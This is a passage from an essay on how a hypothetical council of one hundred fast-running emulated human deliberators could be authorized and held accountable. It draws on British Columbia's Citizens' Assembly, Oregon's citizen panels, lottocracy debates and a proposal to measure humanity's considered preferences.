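Discursive representation therefore suits a hundred people whose job is to lay out the arguments for everyone else, but it gives much weaker support to a hundred who decide. If the hundred deciding on the one-child proposal made sure that every side had an able advocate, a couple who wanted a second child could still complain that other people had made the decision for them, though not that their reasons had been ignored.

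## How could humanity authorize the deliberators and hold them to account?

A couple who wanted a second child would have less to complain about if they had helped to appoint the hundred, or could vote to overturn the one-child rule. In most democracies, elections provide both authorization and accountability, because voters appoint someone and then judge their record a few years later. The hundred sit only once, so the organizers would have to arrange authorization and accountability separately.

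### Four ways to authorize the hundred

Only a worldwide election would let voters choose the particular deliberators after hearing what they stood for. But Mansbridge points out that campaigns tend to select people ambitious enough to endure them. Such ambition doesn't obviously qualify someone for a century of moral thought. Emulation adds a delay, because the builders preserve and scan a brain only after death. A woman who won a seat at forty might not take it up for another forty years, and by then many of her voters would have died.

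A lottery for the 100 seats gives each of the world's 8 billion people the same one-in-80-million chance, and nobody can buy a place. But being entered in a draw doesn't mean people have consented to anything, and those who aren't chosen have no share in the power and give the winners no instructions. A lottery therefore needs another source of authority. In 2003 the Canadian province of British Columbia set up the Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform, whose members were chosen by lot, to review its voting system. The elected legislature unanimously approved its terms of reference, according to the assembly's final report, *Making Every Vote Count* (2004). No elected world legislature exists to do the same for the 100 deliberators.

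The organizers could instead hold a referendum on the whole scheme before it starts. Voters would consent to a procedure without knowing its result, so the ballot would have to state who would deliberate, about which questions, and what would happen to the verdict. British Columbia's assembly only had to decide how votes should turn into seats. When people at its hearings complained about how parties chose their candidates, it noted the complaints and made no recommendation. The hundred could hardly work within such narrow limits, because a century of thought may change which questions seem worth asking.

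A referendum also needs a threshold for approval. British Columbia's 2005 referendum on electoral reform required 60% of all valid votes and a majority in at least 48 of the 79 electoral districts (Elections BC, *Chief Electoral Officer Announces Results of the Referendum on Electoral Reform*, 2005). A worldwide version might require 60% of voters and a majority in three-fifths of countries. The second requirement would stop a few populous countries from deciding for the rest, but it would also give Tuvalu's 10,000 or so people as much weight as India's 1.4 billion. Under any rule, children and people who voted no would not have consented.

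Ratification is a vote on the verdict itself. It lets the couple reject the one-child rule, and it works even if the hundred were badly chosen, since people can adopt a good proposal from a dubious committee. It leaves the decision with the voters, so it doesn't give the hundred a right to decide. But the hundred would still control what appears on the ballot. If they studied twenty possible futures and put forward one, voters could only accept it or keep things as they are.

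### Punishing and explaining

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jane Mansbridge distinguishes two meanings of accountability. In the first, people can punish a representative who serves them badly, usually by voting that person out. In the second, the representative explains what they did and why. She calls this narrative accountability when the explanation goes only one way. Her example is the United States Supreme Court, whose judges publish their reasons without taking questions from the public. In deliberative accountability, both sides ask and answer questions, and they find out whether they still agree and whether their grounds for agreeing have changed.

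Punishing emulated people is awkward because switching one off for good may end a life, which is a harsher penalty than voting a senator out of office. A milder penalty would be to take the person off the council, let her go on living at ordinary speed, and start one of the paused reserves in her place.

The encyclopedia also lists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane's seven ways of constraining unelected international bodies. Several would work poorly here. Funders could withhold money for the hundred's computer time, but that gives power to whoever pays. Courts can punish crimes, but making a bad moral argument isn't a crime. Concern for reputation would do little to constrain people who know only 99 colleagues. Peer review looks more promising, because a second emulated group could check the first's work at the same speed, though it would share the interests that all emulated people have.

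Someone also has to notice when the deliberators go wrong. Mansbridge borrows a distinction between police patrols, in which overseers inspect continuously, and fire alarms, in which they wait for complaints. Fire alarms usually take less work, because citizens can tell when an agency has mistreated them. But the hundred would need patrols, because their reasoning would affect nobody outside until the institution acted on it, and by then a complaint might be too late.

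It is harder to say how much the patrols should publish. Mansbridge thinks full openness can harm a negotiation, because people need to say privately that they understand the other side. She prefers to publish the procedures, facts and reasons but keep some of the discussion private. An emulated Catholic might never explore a doubt if a billion fellow believers would read about it. But published reasons may not show what changed the deliberators' minds. The organizers could let a small panel of living people read everything but publish only evidence that something had gone wrong.

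### What speed does to accountability

If the hundred deliberators run a thousand times faster than real time, a monthly report comes out every 83 years of their time. The public would see only one report, about a week before the verdict. Removing a deliberator would be no easier. If a vote on her removal took two months to organize, that would be 167 years of her time, and the deliberation would already be over.

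The deliberators would therefore have to pause while people outside responded. They would not feel the pauses, since the program would resume from exactly the state in which it stopped. Suppose they pause for a three-month consultation after every five years of their own time, 20 times in all. Each of those five-year periods would take less than two calendar days, but the consultations would take five calendar years in total, however fast the deliberators think.

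| Speed compared with life | Time for a century of thought | Total with 20 consultations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10 years | 15 years |
| 100 times | 1 year | 6 years |
| 1,000 times | 5 weeks | 5.1 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 53 minutes | 5 years |

At a thousand times normal speed, thinking takes up only 2% of the total time. Running the hundred emulated people at a tenth of that speed would add less than a year and need about a tenth of the computing power at any moment. Emulation would still be far quicker than waiting a century for living people to do the same work, but there would be little reason to run it at extreme speed.

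Three months is enough time to check the record if people share the work. If each deliberator speaks for an hour a day, the group produces 182,500 hours of talk in five years. About 250 people listening for eight hours a day could hear all of it in one three-month consultation. Everyone else would have to rely on those 250, but could at least choose, question and replace them.

The deliberators could take in far more than that. British Columbia's assembly held 50 public hearings for a population of about 4 million. At the same rate, 8 billion people would need 100,000 hearings. If the hundred deliberators divided the recordings among themselves, each would watch 1,000 three-hour hearings, which would take a year of eight-hour days for the deliberator, or about nine hours in the outside world. But they couldn't answer the people in the recordings. To attend the hearings and take questions,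 each deliberator would have to slow down to ordinary speed and, at two hearings a day, would need well over a year. Two-way accountability would therefore reach only a small fraction of people directly.

The rule for consultations that end without a clear result also matters. If the program restarts automatically, opponents have three months to organize resistance worldwide, whereas if it stays paused until people vote to continue, its supporters have to do the organizing. Staying paused suits a project that may end in something irreversible. It also comes closer to Iris Marion Young's view, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that representation is democratic when it keeps moving between authorization and accountability. But twenty worldwide votes in five years would exhaust most voters. A standing assembly of living people could approve the routine restarts and call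 a general vote only when something worried it.

Living people could also be given the right to pause the hundred by petition. Mansbridge suggests a similar right for citizens, who should be able to collect enough signatures to make officials answer questions at a public hearing, or to have a decision examined by an assembly drawn by lot. To use a pause in time, petitioners would need some warning of where the hundred's argument was heading, because less than two days would pass between consultations.

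### British Columbia's citizens and voters

The political theorist Mark Warren uses the term "citizen representatives" for unelected lay people who represent other citizens. His main example is British Columbia's assembly, which combined a lottery for members with a public vote on their proposal. According to the British Columbia Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform, its staff sent letters to 23,034 people chosen at random from the voters' list. Of these, 1,715 replied that they were interested and 964 came to a selection meeting. The staff then drew one man and one woman from each of the 79 districts. That draw selected no one from the province's First Nations, so the staff held a second draw for two Aboriginal members, which brought the assembly to 161 people, including the chair.

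Only about 7% of those who received a letter expressed interest in giving up weekends to take part. The hundred would have to give up their brains, so a lottery to choose them would probably have even more trouble finding people who were both typical and willing.

Over eleven months, the assembly's members studied voting systems, heard from the public and then debated. In October 2004 they voted 146 to 7 to recommend the single transferable vote, in which voters rank candidates and each district elects several members. When the public voted the following May, Elections BC recorded 57.69% in favor and a majority in 77 of the 79 districts. Overall support fell short of the required 60%, so the result did not bind the government.

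About 95% of the assembly supported a proposal that then won 58% of the public vote. Some of that gap may have existed from the start, because people who already wanted a new voting system were more likely to volunteer. Much of it probably came from eleven months of study that other voters had not done, and a century of study could open a much wider gap.

*Can Deliberative Minipublics Address the Cognitive Challenges of Democratic Citizenship?* (Warren and Gastil, 2015) draws on surveys of how those voters decided. Most knew little about the proposed system, so they asked who was proposing it. Roughly three-fifths mainly wanted to know whether the assembly's members were people like themselves who had the public interest in mind. A better-educated group also asked whether the members were competent. In both groups, people who knew more about the assembly were more likely to vote yes.

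The government put the proposal to voters again in 2009, and 39.1% voted in favor, according to the Legislative Assembly of British Columbia. Warren and Gastil think support fell because people had forgotten the citizens' assembly and could no longer rely on its judgment. That is plausible, but memories of the 2001 election had also faded a good deal since 2005. Opposition parties had won 42% of the vote in that election but only two of the 79 seats. People who already liked the reform may also have taken more interest in the assembly, which would explain part of the link between knowing about it and voting yes.

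Asking whether the members are people like oneself works reasonably well for an assembly that meets on weekends for eleven months and then disbands. For the hundred, the reassurance this gives at the start would be misleading by the end. A voter might trust the emulated nurse because of an interview recorded before her scan, although she would have experienced a century since then. She would also have served longer than any professional politician, so Warren's description of a lay citizen would no longer fit her.

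The Global Assembly of 2021 was closer to the hundred in size and reach. About 100 people, drawn by lot to mirror the world's population, met online to discuss the climate crisis and presented a declaration at that year's United Nations climate conference in Glasgow. The assembly showed that people with different languages and levels of schooling can deliberate together. We can learn less from it about authorization, because no government had agreed to act on the declaration and no public voted on it.

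### Rule by lot and blind deference

In *Lottocracy* (2024), the philosopher Alexander Guerrero proposes replacing the elected legislature with many assemblies drawn by lot, each covering one area of policy and hearing from experts before it decides. He argues that elections do a poor job of holding politicians to account, because most voters know too little about what their representatives do to reward or punish them sensibly, while wealthy interests know a great deal and pay for campaigns. In his 2014 version of the proposal, each assembly has 300 members who serve for three years, and a third of them leave each year.

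If Guerrero is right, the hundred would lose little by never facing an election, but they would lack the turnover and narrow tasks on which his safeguards depend. Over a century, one of his assemblies would seat about 10,000 people, each dealing with a single subject for three years before going back to live under the laws they had made. The hundred would be the same people throughout and would consider almost everything. They would not need campaign money, but they would depend completely on whoever owned the computers running them.

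In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to giving such assemblies the final say. She argues that an assembly drawn by lot resembles the public only until its members start to study and debate, because their opinions then move away from the public's. The better the members deliberate, the less their conclusions match what the public thinks. Everyone else has to obey conclusions they didn't reach and can't control, which Lafont calls blind deference. In *The Contours of Participatory Democracy in the 21st Century* (Lafont, Mansbridge and Warren, 2021), a published discussion, she says that empowering the few who take part merely creates another shortcut around the rest of the citizens, even if those few are ordinary people.

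An Oregon panel shows how quickly opinions can change. Since 2010, the state has brought together small groups of voters to study upcoming ballot measures. In that first year, 24 people spent five days on a measure to impose mandatory minimum prison sentences. According to Warren and Gastil, nearly 70% of voters had supported it beforehand, and most panelists said they arrived undecided. The panel ended up opposing it 21 to 3. If the panel had made the decision, 21 people would have overruled most of the state's voters after five days of study.

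In *The Lottocratic Mentality* (2024), Lafont and the political theorist Nadia Urbinati extend the criticism to proposals such as Guerrero's. They argue that replacing elections with lotteries would take away the vote, a power all citizens hold equally, and give them a small chance of selection in return. For the hundred, that chance would be one in 80 million, and there would be only one draw.

Warren and Gastil offer a partial answer to the charge of blind deference. They treat trust as a judgment that people can make well or badly, whereas Burke expected voters to suspend their own judgment. A person trusts well if there is good evidence that the trustee is competent and has compatible interests. By that standard, trusting the hundred would be reasonable for the first few years, while people outside still had fresh evidence about them, but less reasonable later unless the consultations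 kept supplying more. Lafont could reply that even well-founded trust gives people no control over a decision once others have the power to make it.

Making the hundred advisory would meet much of Lafont's objection. She welcomes assemblies that warn the public about neglected problems, or that give campaigners evidence to use against a settled majority. The Oregon panel, which was advisory, wrote one page of findings with arguments for and against the measure, and the state sent it to every registered household. In an experiment that Warren and Gastil report, about two-thirds of voters who had not seen the page supported the measure, compared with 40% of those who had read it. Oregon's voters remained free to disagree with the panel, and they passed the measure with about 57% of the vote.

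The hundred would be advisory in the same sense only if the institution waited for the public to decide. If it adopted their advice within a day, calling them advisory would make no difference. Even with a long wait, billions of people might assume that advice based on a century of thought must be right and stop debating the question. The advice would therefore need to include the strongest case against it, written by the deliberators who disagreed.

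In her discussion with Lafont and colleagues, Mansbridge described a useful model from Bogotá, where one assembly drawn by lot sets the agenda, a second proposes action, and a third checks what the government has done. The organizers could give the hundred the middle role in a similar sequence. A living assembly would choose the questions, the hundred would spend five years of their time on them, and another living assembly would examine the answers and decide which should go to a public vote.

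### Ratifying a verdict that few can follow

People often consent sensibly without following the reasoning behind a proposal, so a vote to ratify can be a real choice even if most voters can't follow the hundred's reasoning. A patient can agree to an operation without knowing how the surgeon chose it, as long as she understands what it will do to her and what will probably happen if she refuses. Similarly, voters could understand a limit of one child per couple without reading a century of argument for it.

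The comparison is weaker for verdicts that mostly affect other people. A patient consents for herself, but someone who votes on how many minds the far future should contain is mostly deciding for those minds. The comparison fails completely if the verdict depends on concepts that only the deliberators share. A yes vote would then show only that voters trusted the deliberators, and it would be worth no more than the voters' reasons for that trust.

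A few hundred living people, drawn by lot, could help voters by studying the deliberators' reasoning on their behalf. They would spend a year with the full record, question the deliberators at ordinary speed, and then write a short statement for voters, as the Oregon panel did. Voters would still be relying on other people's judgment, but those people would have lived among them until the year before. If the panel couldn't explain the verdict, voters would have a good reason to vote no.

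Even voters who understand very little can protect what they have by voting no. This protection is most valuable when the present is bearable and delay does little harm, and the long reflection assumes both. But the hundred could keep trying. After losing a vote, they could spend 50 years of their time on a revised proposal and return with it in 18 days. With each defeat, they would learn more about what persuades people, whether or not it is true. Even if they learned nothing, a bad proposal with a 10% chance of passing each time would have a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten votes.

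The organizers could limit how often the hundred may resubmit a proposal, and could require two yes votes several years apart before any irreversible action. British Columbia's assembly wanted citizens to help review its new voting system after three elections. A review is of no use if the change can't be undone, so the nearest substitute is a second vote beforehand. That vote could change the result. If a bare majority had been enough, the province's reform would have passed in 2005 but failed a second vote four years later.

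### Checking a verdict against people's own judgments

A referendum only lets people answer yes or no, so the result doesn't show which part of a verdict they object to. Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, suggest recording people's judgments in much more detail, so that governments, companies and AI systems can act on them. They define the "will of humanity" as the set of every person's final, considered preferences among all possible futures, meaning the preferences that determine what the person voluntarily does.

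They represent this will as a large table with a row for each person and a column for each item, such as a wish or a statement of values. The entry *w*ᵢⱼ says how well item *j* fits the will of person *i*. If *m*ⱼₖ says how well the same item fits a possible future *k*, then that future's fit with the person's will is

Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *m*ⱼₖ

Suppose the hundred propose that people should live for a thousand years. The example below uses two items and a scale from −1 (complete conflict) to 1 (complete agreement).

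| Item | Fit with the proposed future | Fit with a nurse's will | Fit with a farmer's will |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody dies of disease | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Each generation makes way for the next | −0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Total for the proposal | | 0.45 | −0.41 |

The nurse's total is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.45, so the proposal suits her, while the farmer's total is negative. Konya and colleagues deliberately don't say how to combine such totals into one decision, so their definition can be used to show that people disagree, but not to settle whose view should prevail. The figures for the proposed future are predictions, and whoever supplies them has great influence over the result, so the organizers would be unwise to leave that job to the hundred.

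Nobody could fill in the whole table. Konya and colleagues calculate that if every person on Earth contributed one item and then judged items nonstop for a year, at ten seconds each, they would complete 0.04% of it. Checking a single verdict is much easier. If 10,000 randomly chosen people each judged 100 items, each person would need about 17 minutes, and the share who agreed with any item would be accurate to within about one percentage point.

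An ordinary opinion poll would not satisfy the definition, however, because Konya and colleagues hold that people reveal their will only through voluntary actions whose effect on the future they understand. The organizers would have to promise in advance that the answers would affect the outcome. For example, they could promise to send back to the hundred any part of the verdict that had a negative total for most of the sample.

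The check would still measure only what people want now. Konya and colleagues partly allow for this by separating preferences that rest on a factual mistake from those people would keep if they understood the facts. One man might oppose thousand-year lives because he expects 900 years of frailty, and he may change his answer when he learns that people would stay healthy. Another might already know this and still believe that a life ought to end sooner. He might still vote no even if the hundred explained their reasons at every consultation for five years and he understood them all.
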